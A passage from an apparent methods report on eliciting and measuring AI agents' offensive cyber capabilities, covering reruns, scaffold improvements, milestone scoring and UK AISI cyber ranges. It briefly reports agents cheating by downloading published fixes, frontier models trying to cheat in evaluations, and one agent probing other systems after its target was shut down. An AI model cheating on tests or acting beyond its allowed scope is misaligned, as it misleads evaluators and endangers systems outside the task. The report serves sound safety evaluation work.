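Even with reruns, researchers disagree about which step to blame. CausalFlow, a method from Bonagiri and colleagues, uses a generous rule. A language model writes three small corrections for each step of a failed run, and the step counts as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed, so several steps can qualify. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks, but the researchers executed the rest of the run only for programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted the outcome.

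CausalFlow's rule also allows three reruns, any of which could succeed by luck. If the agent's later choices vary and an unchanged rerun would succeed 27.7% of the time, at least one of three reruns will succeed about 62% of the time, even if the corrections do nothing.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026; not the Shah of the Google DeepMind paper) has the same model take the step again without any correction, continues the run many times, and reports how much the range of outcomes shifts, with a margin of error. Shah points out that an early, irrelevant step will also show an effect, because restarting there gives the agent another try at everything that follows. The email in the refund task is an example. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which another try still makes a clear difference.

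The step at fault is the earliest one under the usual definition and the latest under Shah's rule, so the two can differ for the same run. Suppose the tariff agent drops two bills at step 5, could have noticed they were missing when it checked its total at step 9, and submits its answer at step 10. The step at fault is step 5 under the usual definition and may be step 9 under Shah's rule. Both are useful to an evaluator who cares about human help, because the earlier step shows what went wrong and the interval between them is the time a partner would have had to notice the error.

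In that run, either reading all the bills or catching the gap would have prevented the failure, so CausalFlow would assign full responsibility to both steps. Shah also offers a way to divide the blame by averaging how much each step contributes with the other steps held fixed or redrawn. In a test with two equally responsible steps and a 91% total effect, this calculation gave them 44 and 45 points. So far Shah has validated the method only on synthetic examples like this one. Neither approach helps much when a run contains two mistakes that would each cause failure on its own, because correcting one leaves the other in place.

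Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a stricter reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. Researchers would have to run the agent with the alternative history instead of predicting what it would do, start the run from a restored state, and publish a measurement of how faithfully they restored that state. They report that several existing methods rerun agents, but none publishes that measurement.

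They show why it matters with a test that uses no language model. They saved 24 states of a simulated task whose tools fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed sequence of actions. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once they saved that too, every difference disappeared.

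Unchanged reruns from a restored state would not have revealed this fault, because they would all have shared it. Comparing them with the changed reruns is still fair, but the result may describe a slightly different situation from the one in which the agent failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that the final grade never differed in their test, so some restoration errors may not matter. An evaluator can check whether they do by comparing the restored state with a second continuation rebuilt from the recorded actions. This check is probably more important for simulated networks, which run clocks and background programs, than for an office simulation.

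### What the content of the fix shows

A successful rerun locates the problem, but the content of the fix helps show whether the agent lacked knowledge. CausalFlow prioritizes the correction that changes the least text, but the length of a change is a poor guide to whether it adds knowledge. Changing one number can supply the fact the agent was missing, while a long reminder of the agent's own earlier results adds nothing new.

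The fixes below for the tariff task each add more information than the one before. The evaluator should start at the top and stop at the first that works.

| Fix | Example | Likely reading if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Take the step again | The agent chooses another next action | Execution deficit: the agent can do the step, but not consistently |
| Restore something it had found | Put the two lost totals back in view | Execution deficit: lost context |
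| Ask for a check | "Check your method before you answer" | Execution deficit: the agent can correct itself when asked |
| Point to a source | "Read the supplier's price list" | The agent can use the information but did not look for it |
| State a subject fact | "Add the standing charge" | Knowledge deficit, unless the model already knew the fact |
| Supply the result | Give the cost of each tariff | Unclear, because the fix did the work |

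*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way to test the second kind of fix with little compute. The test keeps everything before one decision the same, edits only what the model sees at that point, and compares the next actions the model chooses with and without the edit. This avoids a full rerun, whose later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. But a better next action doesn't guarantee that the run will succeed, so the evaluator should continue a few of the runs to the end.

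A test that adds a message needs a control message, because any interruption might make an agent reconsider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent that ignored the standing charge succeeds in 2 of 10 unchanged reruns, 3 of 10 when asked to check its method, and 9 of 10 when told to add the standing charge. Telling the agent about the charge helped far more than asking it to check, which points to missing knowledge. If the request to check had raised successes to 8 of 10, the model must have known about the charge, or worked it out, and failed to apply it.

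If the model can answer the paired question on standing charges, the instruction was only a reminder of something it already knew, and the failure was one of execution. A weak fix that doesn't work is less informative, because the evaluator may have changed the wrong step or a second mistake may have spoiled the run later.

People can sometimes give a useful hint without having the information themselves. In some of Canale and Soulis's tasks, part of the information was in photographs and QR codes. Two of the 13 models could not see images, yet their corrections worked about as well as the average across all the models (42 and 39 points, against 39). In 17 of the 33 failures of this kind, the agent had never opened an attachment, and the fix was often to make it do so. A novice could likewise tell an agent to open a technical document without understanding the document.

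However, whoever diagnoses a finished run has an advantage over a partner working alongside the agent, because they already know the run failed. Canale and Soulis also had models watch the runs live, with one chance to step in. GPT-6.1 Sol's average effect fell from 45 points with hindsight to 31 when watching live, although three other models showed no clear drop. A correction that rescues a failed run therefore shows that help could have worked, but not that a person would have given it in time.

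The method also helps little when an agent runs out of budget. Canale and Soulis excluded such runs because one corrected action can't make up for inefficiency throughout a run. To find out whether those agents could have finished, the evaluator has to give them more budget or a better scaffold.

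## Improving the scaffold and budget before accepting a low score

An agent that runs out of budget may have used its turns doing a calculation without a program for it, or rereading a file that its scaffold had dropped from the context. To test for such causes, the evaluator changes the scaffold or the budget and reruns the whole task with the same model.

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. If a new scaffold raises the score while the weights stay the same, the model already had the ability it needed, so the earlier failure did not show the limit of what it can do. This assumes that the new scaffold doesn't contain the missing knowledge, and that the old one would not have done as well on a second run. A score that stays low is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because it shows only that the model failed with the scaffolds the evaluators tried.

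| Deficit | Sign in the log | Change to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The agent calls a program that isn't there, or does long sums without running code | Install the programs the agent tries to use |
| Poor context handling | It repeats work or contradicts an earlier finding | Keep its reasoning, and summarise old messages instead of deleting them |
| No checking | It submits a wrong answer with budget left | Let it test an answer before submitting |
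| Single attempt | It fails in some runs and succeeds in others | Allow several fresh attempts |
| Tight limits | It has the answer but no turn left to submit it | Raise the limits on turns, time and tokens |

### The reversals of 2024

The best-known reversals date from 2024 and are outdated as measures of what AI can do, but they show clearly how a weak scaffold can hide an ability.

Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 includes tests in which a model has to find flaws in small programs. The best scores were 5% on the buffer overflow tests and 24% on the advanced memory corruption tests. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber exploitation in their present state. But each model had to give a single answer from a program's source code, without writing out any reasoning or testing anything.

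Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, built a scaffold called Naptime. It gave models room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on each answer, with up to 16 steps per attempt. The best scores rose to 100% and 76%. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo separate the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts:

| Test | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
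|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, without an easy shortcut | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On the buffer overflow tests, the tools accounted for most of the improvement. On the memory corruption tests, neither the tools nor the extra attempts helped much alone, but together they more than doubled the score, to 76%. That score is too high, though, because some of the test programs had a much easier solution that their designers had not intended. Without that solution, the score was 55%.

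Scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges for high-school students, are harder to compare because they come from different models and different numbers of tasks. In the original study, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks. Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 (29%) for Gemini 1.0, and a scaffold called EnIGMA, which added interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) later reported 81 of 85 (95%) in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. If all 72 tasks that EnIGMA solved were among the 85 that Turtayev and colleagues kept, it would have scored 85% on those.

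The two final figures that get cited, 95% and 92%, both come from Turtayev and colleagues. In the 95% result, GPT-4o chose the actions and o1-preview, a model built for longer reasoning, wrote the plan. GPT-4o doing both jobs solved 79 of 85 tasks (92%). Each version had five attempts per task. Evaluators making a claim about one model should use the 92% figure, as Petrov and Volkov (2025) do in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

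The fairest baseline for that figure is also GPT-4o's own score. In a scaffold close to the original, it solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten, so at least 42 points of the rise to 92% came from changes other than extra attempts. The old scaffold showed the agent only its last five actions and 500 characters of each result, and stopped after ten actions. Agents often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. The new scaffold kept the whole history, allowed 30 turns, enforced a valid output format, prompted the model to reason before each action and included programs that the model had tried to use. When the team undid these changes one at a time, the agent solved three to eight fewer tasks in each test, so no single change explains the gain.

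METR's 2024 study of post-training enhancements found much smaller gains from scaffolds. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, few of them about hacking. With the same simple scaffold, GPT-4 scored 5% after its initial training and 30% after OpenAI's further training. METR's own additions, including more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions, raised the score to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the weights, which matters for attackers who can fine-tune a model. METR took this as some evidence that it is hard to dramatically improve an agent that is already well trained. However, two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a poor choice of scaffold can lower a score.

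### Changes of scaffold since then

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker with very little money could improve an agent. They started with an open-weight model that solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks in one attempt. With eight hours on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, they raised that rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. More attempts and longer runs also helped. The model received no outside knowledge except whether it had solved the task.

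Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, tested their organisation's scaffolds against those of outsiders by opening two hacking competitions to AI teams in March 2025. They aimed to make the first hard enough that their agent from the InterCode-CTF study would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14 of 20, while four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another had spent 17 hours.

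The second competition had 62 challenges, and about two-thirds of them required a connection to an outside machine, which Palisade's scaffold could not handle well. The agent design that had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF solved two of the 62, and another team's agent solved 20. The teams did not all use the same model, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. But Palisade would have badly underestimated what was possible if it had relied only on its own agents.

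The clearest same-model comparisons in 2026 come from a harmless test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly to lost context. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

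GPT-6 Astra shows an even larger gap. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for preserving context. Those are the best results across several reasoning settings. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% and 96.7%, so preserving context helped far more than extra reasoning did. ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models on equal terms, but the higher score is the relevant one for an inability argument because an attacker can choose the better scaffold.

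Evidence from harmful-task tests is thinner. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) tested 18 models as attackers on a corporate network, deliberately without a tool menu or other scaffolding. Claude Mythos scored 80 on its index and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. Booz Allen says that with an attack scaffold, Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web, in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, describes this as closing the 67-point gap. But Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the scaffold, so we can't tell how much of the gap it closed. The firm also published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The result is a good reason to test models with scaffolds, but it gives little basis for estimating how much a scaffold adds.

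### Where better scaffolds stop helping

Programming benchmarks offer many more comparisons, and at first they seem to show the same pattern. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software repair tasks with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and included reruns of the same scaffold as a control, which most such comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same one. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, they could bound eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds within five points.

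The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led one of them by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Large gains therefore seem to come from supplying something the model lacked, such as memory or a debugger, and once every scaffold has the essentials, the differences are usually small. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) similarly finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its effectiveness, and that developers' own scaffolds beat the best open-source ones by only 2 to 4 points on recent models.

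Some deficits remain even with a better scaffold or a larger budget. In the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% in 20 attempts without tools and 21% in 20 attempts with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls correctly in one run. Wei and colleagues found that agents often got stuck repeating one command, and raising the limit on rounds did not fix this. GPT-5.6 Sol still had trouble choosing which software flaws to pursue, even with a large computing budget.

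Missing subject knowledge is harder to classify, because a scaffold can supply it through web search or a library of expert procedures. If the score rises only when the scaffold adds this knowledge, the model probably lacked it. The evaluator should still count the higher score if the people in the threat scenario could add the same material, but should not call the original failure an execution failure.

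### When a higher score misleads

Researchers can also improve a scaffold until it fits one test and little else. Turtayev and colleagues developed their agent on the same 85 tasks they used to score it. The design later solved only two of 62 challenges elsewhere, mostly because it lacked a connection to outside machines, so a benchmark score can be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. A scaffold can also transfer badly because its instructions describe tricks that work only on the test tasks.

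A hint is fair only if the attacker would already know what it reveals. On the buffer overflow tests, Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%. Any attacker would know that aim, but not necessarily where the flaw lies. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) warns that when a scaffold makes the critical decisions itself, scores rise and differences between models disappear. The evaluator should list every fact and decision that the scaffold supplies and ask who in the threat scenario would have supplied it.

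Repeated attempts can reward guessing. If a guess succeeds with probability g, the chance that at least one of k guesses succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − g)^k

With g at 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. This effect explains part of GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 2% to 20% without tools, because every success in those runs earned only partial credit and models whose answers varied more were more likely to hit one. *Benchmaxxing*, a post from the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "grade inflation" to report success in at least one of ten attempts with an unlimited budget. That objection is too broad for risk assessment, because an attacker who can test each answer privately does get the extra attempts. But as Wei and colleagues point out, a live system may lock an account or raise an alarm after a failure, and then only the first attempt counts. Evaluators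 should report both the first-attempt and the multiple-attempt score and state which one fits the threat.

More tools also create more ways to cheat. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and those running DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), UK AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it tested for cyber capability had tried to cheat. If a run succeeds only after a change of scaffold, its logs therefore need to be checked for cheating. To test for memorised answers, Turtayev and colleagues also told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two, but the test did not settle how much the model had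 memorised.

### When to stop

Without a stopping rule, evaluators can stop improving the scaffold as soon as the score suits them, whether they want it low or high. A workable rule is to improve the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another. This draws on METR's 2024 guidelines for elicitation and on Wei and colleagues, who split InterCode-CTF into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks with a similar mix of difficulty.

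1. Before changing anything, divide the tasks at random into a development set and a test set, and leave the test set alone.
2. Run the agent on the development set, read the failures and fix the most common causes first.
3. After each change, run the old and new scaffolds several times each. Keep the change if the gain is larger than the difference between reruns.
4. Raise the limits on attempts, turns and tokens until the score levels off.
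5. Stop when all the major causes of failure have had a serious attempt at repair. Stop also if the top five have, and fixing them only uncovers new ones.
6. Freeze the scaffold and run it on the test set. Repair faults in the test and failures with an easy general fix, but leave the rest.

The level-off in step 4 has to be visible in the data. Glazunov and Brand reported results for 20 attempts, but when they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 40 attempts on the original memory corruption tests, its score rose from 53% to 67%. Doubling the number of steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 60% to 76%. A test that stopped at 20 attempts of 16 steps would have missed both gains. If scores keep rising with spending, as they do in some cyber tests, the evaluator can stop at the budget of the attacker being considered and report the score at that cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends a fixed budget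 for security agents because it shows how much capability a given sum buys.

Small test sets make it easy to stop too early. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. Finding no significant improvement on a few dozen tasks may therefore mean only that the test set was too small to detect one reliably.

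The same problem affects checks for overfitting, which compare the development and test scores. If an agent's true success rate is 60% on both of Wei and colleagues' sets, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 10 points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 54 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 36) ≈ 0.105

A 10-point gap between the development and test scores would be unremarkable, and only a gap of about 20 points would be strong evidence of overfitting. If the evaluator finds a gap that large, the next step is to try a scaffold less closely fitted to the development tasks, because overfitting may also have lowered the test score.

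### The margin for later improvement

Even a careful evaluator will miss some improvements, so an inability argument needs a margin between the measured score and the score that would cause concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that resources for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threats. The review rates this policy fairly highly but recommends specifying those resources. Without that information, nobody can judge whether the margin is large enough.

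Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument holds only if the agent finishes fewer than half of its tasks, and that it finishes 30% of 100 test tasks. The sampling error is about 9 points. If a second team, given a week, can raise the score by 8 points, the upper estimate is 47%, which is 3 points below the limit. But an attacker who could fine-tune the model might gain much more than 8 points, and the argument would then fail. Asking a second team to beat the score directly tests the margin, and Palisade's competitions, whose prizes totalled $7,500, suggest that this need not be expensive.

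Adding percentage points to the success rate works badly for long tasks. If an agent has a 5% error rate per step, a scaffold that halved it would raise success over 32 steps from 19% to 44%. For such tasks, the evaluator should apply the margin to the error rate per step, then calculate the resulting success rate.

The margin also has to cover improvements in scaffolds until the next test. A developer that controls access to its model can test it again whenever a much better scaffold appears, and can add safeguards if the score crosses the threshold. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot take them back, so the margin has to cover every scaffold that people may build for that model later.

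## Scoring milestones and restarting from correct states

An evaluator can improve the scaffold and raise the budget and still get a score of zero. Even the three runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of UK AISI's 23-step simulation give little evidence about the final steps. An agent with a 63% chance of completing those steps would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. To learn more, the evaluator has to score intermediate results and then start the agent late in the task.

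### Dividing a task into milestones

A milestone is an intermediate result that someone can check. The tariff task has four obvious ones: correct totals for all twelve bills, the household's usage for the year, the yearly cost on each tariff, and the name of the cheapest tariff. These are results rather than actions, so the agent gets credit whether it adds up the bills by hand or writes a script.

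The people who set milestones usually know a solution already. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) took its milestones from players' published write-ups of ten hacking challenges. SpecterOps, a security company, designed UK AISI's simulated networks, according to AISI's endorsement in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A list of milestones therefore has the same gaps as the solution it is based on. Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that a write-up may skip a reasoning step, merge several actions into one, or describe only one of several routes.

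If each milestone has a definite answer, a program can grade it by comparing answers. Otherwise a person or a language model has to read the log, which is slow for people and unreliable for some models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four people label 60 logs, with two people labelling each log. A log took them several hours at first and less than an hour later, and their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.78. They then had one model summarise each log and another judge the milestones from the summary. The best pair's agreement with the human labels was 0.72. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges agreed with people less often than chance would produce. Evaluators should therefore validate the whole grading process, because even a good judge cannot recover evidence that the summary left out.

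### Milestones that guide the agent

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the biology study's) has 40 competition tasks and was the first open benchmark of its kind to break every task into smaller ones. Each task has a series of short questions, ending with the goal of the whole task. In the guided mode, these questions are used both to guide the agent and to grade it. The agent gets them one at a time, with up to five actions and one answer for each, and moves on whether or not its answer was right.

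| Model | Tasks finished unguided | Tasks finished with questions | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. One task is worth 2.5 points, so with the questions GPT-4o finished two more tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished one fewer. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of questions but finished only four tasks in each mode. The share of questions a model answers can be almost unrelated to the number of tasks it finishes.

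The guided scores are hard to interpret because the questions gave away answers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, GPT-4o failed to say which file contained a flaw, and the next question named the file. GPT-4o got credit for four questions out of five, but in an unguided run it might have made no further progress after that mistake. Guided runs also had a different action limit, which was 25 for a task with five questions, compared with 15 for an unguided run.

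On the hardest task, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, the questions told the models which technique to use, but none could carry it out. The models therefore did not fail merely because they hadn't thought of the technique. They may have lacked the deeper mathematics it required or made mistakes in applying it.

### Milestones that only grade

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 33 simulated break-ins. Each task has between 3 and 13 detailed milestones, grouped into stages that run from finding the target to submitting the answer. The agent never sees the milestones. After a run, GPT-4o searches the log for each milestone in turn, and a person can correct its labels. An agent that also used GPT-4o solved 7 of the 33 tasks (21%) on its own. On the tasks it failed, it reached 39% of the milestones on average, ranging from none to 78%.

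Gioacchini and colleagues also tested a version in which a person gave the agent one piece of the task at a time and chose the next after reading its report. That version solved 21 tasks (64%). They attribute part of the gain to the scaffold clearing the agent's memory after each piece, rather than to the person's guidance.

DeepRed, the benchmark that Al-Kaswan and colleagues built from published write-ups, likewise uses milestones only for grading. They ran ten models three times on each of ten challenges. No agent finished any challenge in their preliminary tests, so pass/fail scoring would probably have put every model at or near zero. With milestones, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 35%, four models scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so these scores don't describe the frontier in 2026.

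Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor planning, weak use of memory and a failure to adapt, rather than to missing knowledge. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 actions. After that, many of them repeated failing commands, started over, or redid work because they had not saved the results. The logs support this diagnosis for the stages the agents reached. But they rarely reached the late stages, and the challenges with the lowest scores involved less common techniques, so missing knowledge may have mattered more than the logs show.

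### Reaching a stage and being able to do it

Milestones yield three measures. The milestone share is the average fraction of milestones the agent reaches. Conditional success is the fraction of runs that complete a stage, out of those that reach it. Clean-restart success is the fraction of runs that complete a stage when the evaluator prepares a correct intermediate state and starts every run from it.

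The table applies them to the tariff task, with invented numbers for 20 unaided runs and 20 clean restarts at each stage.

| Stage | Unaided runs that got there | Unaided runs that completed it | Conditional success | Clean-restart success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total all twelve bills | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| Work out the year's usage | 12 | 9 | 75% | 95% |
| Price every tariff | 9 | 2 | 22% | 25% |
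| Name the cheapest | 2 | 2 | 100% | 90% |

The agent reaches 25 of 80 possible milestones (31%). This is more informative than its 10% pass rate, but it does not show which stage is the obstacle. The success rate at each stage, among runs that reached it, points to the pricing stage. This measure is almost useless for the last stage, though, because only two runs got that far. Both succeeded, but an agent with only a 22% chance of naming the right tariff would still succeed both times about 5% of the time. Twenty restarts from a correct state put the last stage's success rate at about 90%. If all twenty had failed, the evaluator could have been fairly confident that the true rate was below 14%.

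Another weakness of conditional success is that the runs that reach a late stage are not typical. On AutoPenBench's 11 tasks with publicly known flaws, the autonomous agent always found the target. It completed the next stage on 6 of the 11 tasks (55%), identified the right weakness on 5 of those 6 (83%), and set up the attack correctly on 3 of those 5 (60%). The last figure does not measure how well the agent would have set up the attack on the six tasks it had already failed, which may have been harder throughout. With a person guiding it, the agent got past the first three stages on all 11 tasks and carried out the attack on 82% of them. This resembles a clean restart because the agent reached the late stage on every task, but the person was still helping at that point.

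A clean restart differs from a rerun that corrects one step of a failed run, because the agent starts without its own history. It has neither the mistakes it would have made earlier nor the understanding it would have gained. The evaluator can prepare one as follows:

1. Work through a known solution and save the environment at each milestone.
2. Write a short briefing with the results that the agent would have found by then.
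3. Carry out the rest of the known solution from the saved state several times, to check that the task is still possible.
4. Start the agent there in fresh runs, with the same model, scaffold and tools.

Evaluators should stop the agent before they reset anything. In one DeepRed run, shutting down the target machine did not stop the agent, which went on to scan the local network and probe other systems until the researchers intervened.

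### The UK AISI cyber ranges

UK AISI has published milestone scores for much longer tasks than these. The tasks take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines with planted weaknesses. The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate attack that GPT-5.6 Sol finished in most of its runs. The attacker starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines. The Decoder describes nine named milestones in the attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

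*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study that introduced both ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Progress was roughly linear in the logarithm of the budget:

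steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about b steps. For Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens, b is about 6, so extrapolating to a billion tokens gives an average of about 22 steps. A step count therefore means little without the token budget. A user needs only money, not technical skill, to increase that budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85.

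The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps corresponded to about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated a human expert would need, or 43%. (Its later posts estimate 20 hours for the whole range.) The remaining steps were longer on average, so the share of steps overstated how much of the work the agent had done.

In 2026 the newest models began to finish The Last Ones. The table gives results at 100 million tokens, from AISI's posts, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol and a chart that The Decoder reproduces.

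| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly all | 7 of 10 |

An average step count doesn't show how many runs finished the task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that three of ten runs completed all 32 steps and that the average across all ten was 22. The seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 did. Mythos Preview's higher average therefore came largely from the three completed runs.

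Performance on isolated skills can hint at why an agent failed. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of separate exercises, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed a token limit. Each of these six tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Yet the model finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs. This looks more like trouble sustaining a long attack than missing skills, although the exercises cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires.

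GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. It was about as good as Opus 4.6 on AISI's isolated exercises, which again suggests an execution deficit. But AISI cautions that step counts alone do not show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain the planning. Restarting it from a correct state just past step 11 would help distinguish the two.

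### A specialist skill that nobody tested

A score on Cooling Tower can reflect a different skill from the one in its title. In the original study, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and the best run completed three. Mythos Preview could not complete the range either when AISI tested it in April 2026. Someone making an inability argument might have cited this failure as evidence that the model could not attack industrial equipment.

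Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before reaching the industrial part. AISI noted that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The run had not tested that skill, but clean restarts at the first industrial step would have tested it.

About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Those runs show that the newer version had the specialist skill, but the April version may have lacked it, since Anthropic may have improved both parts of the model's ability in between. Either way, the April version's score of zero gave no basis for a claim about industrial attacks, and a developer that had relied on it would have needed a new argument within weeks.

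### What the pattern of failures suggests

An evaluator who has both unaided runs and clean restarts can compare where they fail.

| Unaided runs | Clean restarts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fail at many different stages | Mostly succeed at every stage | Execution deficit: occasional errors over a long task |
| Fail mostly at one stage | Succeed at that stage | Execution deficit: lost context, or an unnoticed error from earlier |
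| Fail mostly at one stage | Fail there too | Missing knowledge, or a fault in the task |
| Stop before the late stages | Succeed at the late stages | The agent can do the late work once something gets it there |
| Stop before the late stages | Fail at the late stages | The early obstacle was hiding another one |

The tariff agent fits several rows. It fails to total the bills in 8 of 20 runs. If it misses a different bill each time, those failures look like slips. It struggles with pricing from both its own state and a clean one, which points to the standing charge or a faulty price list.

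If only the clean-restart rate at each stage mattered, the tariff agent would finish 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.90, or about 13%, of its runs. It finished 10%, which is close. A much lower figure would have meant that something carried over between stages was causing failures, such as a forgotten total, an undetected error or a budget that earlier stages had used up. Clean restarts remove all of these because each one begins with a fresh memory and budget.

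An agent may fail repeatedly at one stage, even from a clean restart, for reasons other than missing knowledge. The reference solution may no longer work, which step 3 of the procedure would reveal. The model may refuse at the point where the task becomes openly harmful, so the restart logs also need checking for refusals. Or the stage may have many steps, and the agent may fail through the same kind of slips that ruin long tasks. The evaluator can test this by splitting the stage in two and restarting from the middle. If the agent completes both halves separately, length was the problem. If it still fails one half nearly every time, the evaluator can ask the paired knowledge questions for that half and try supplying the missing fact.

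### Tasks with more than one route

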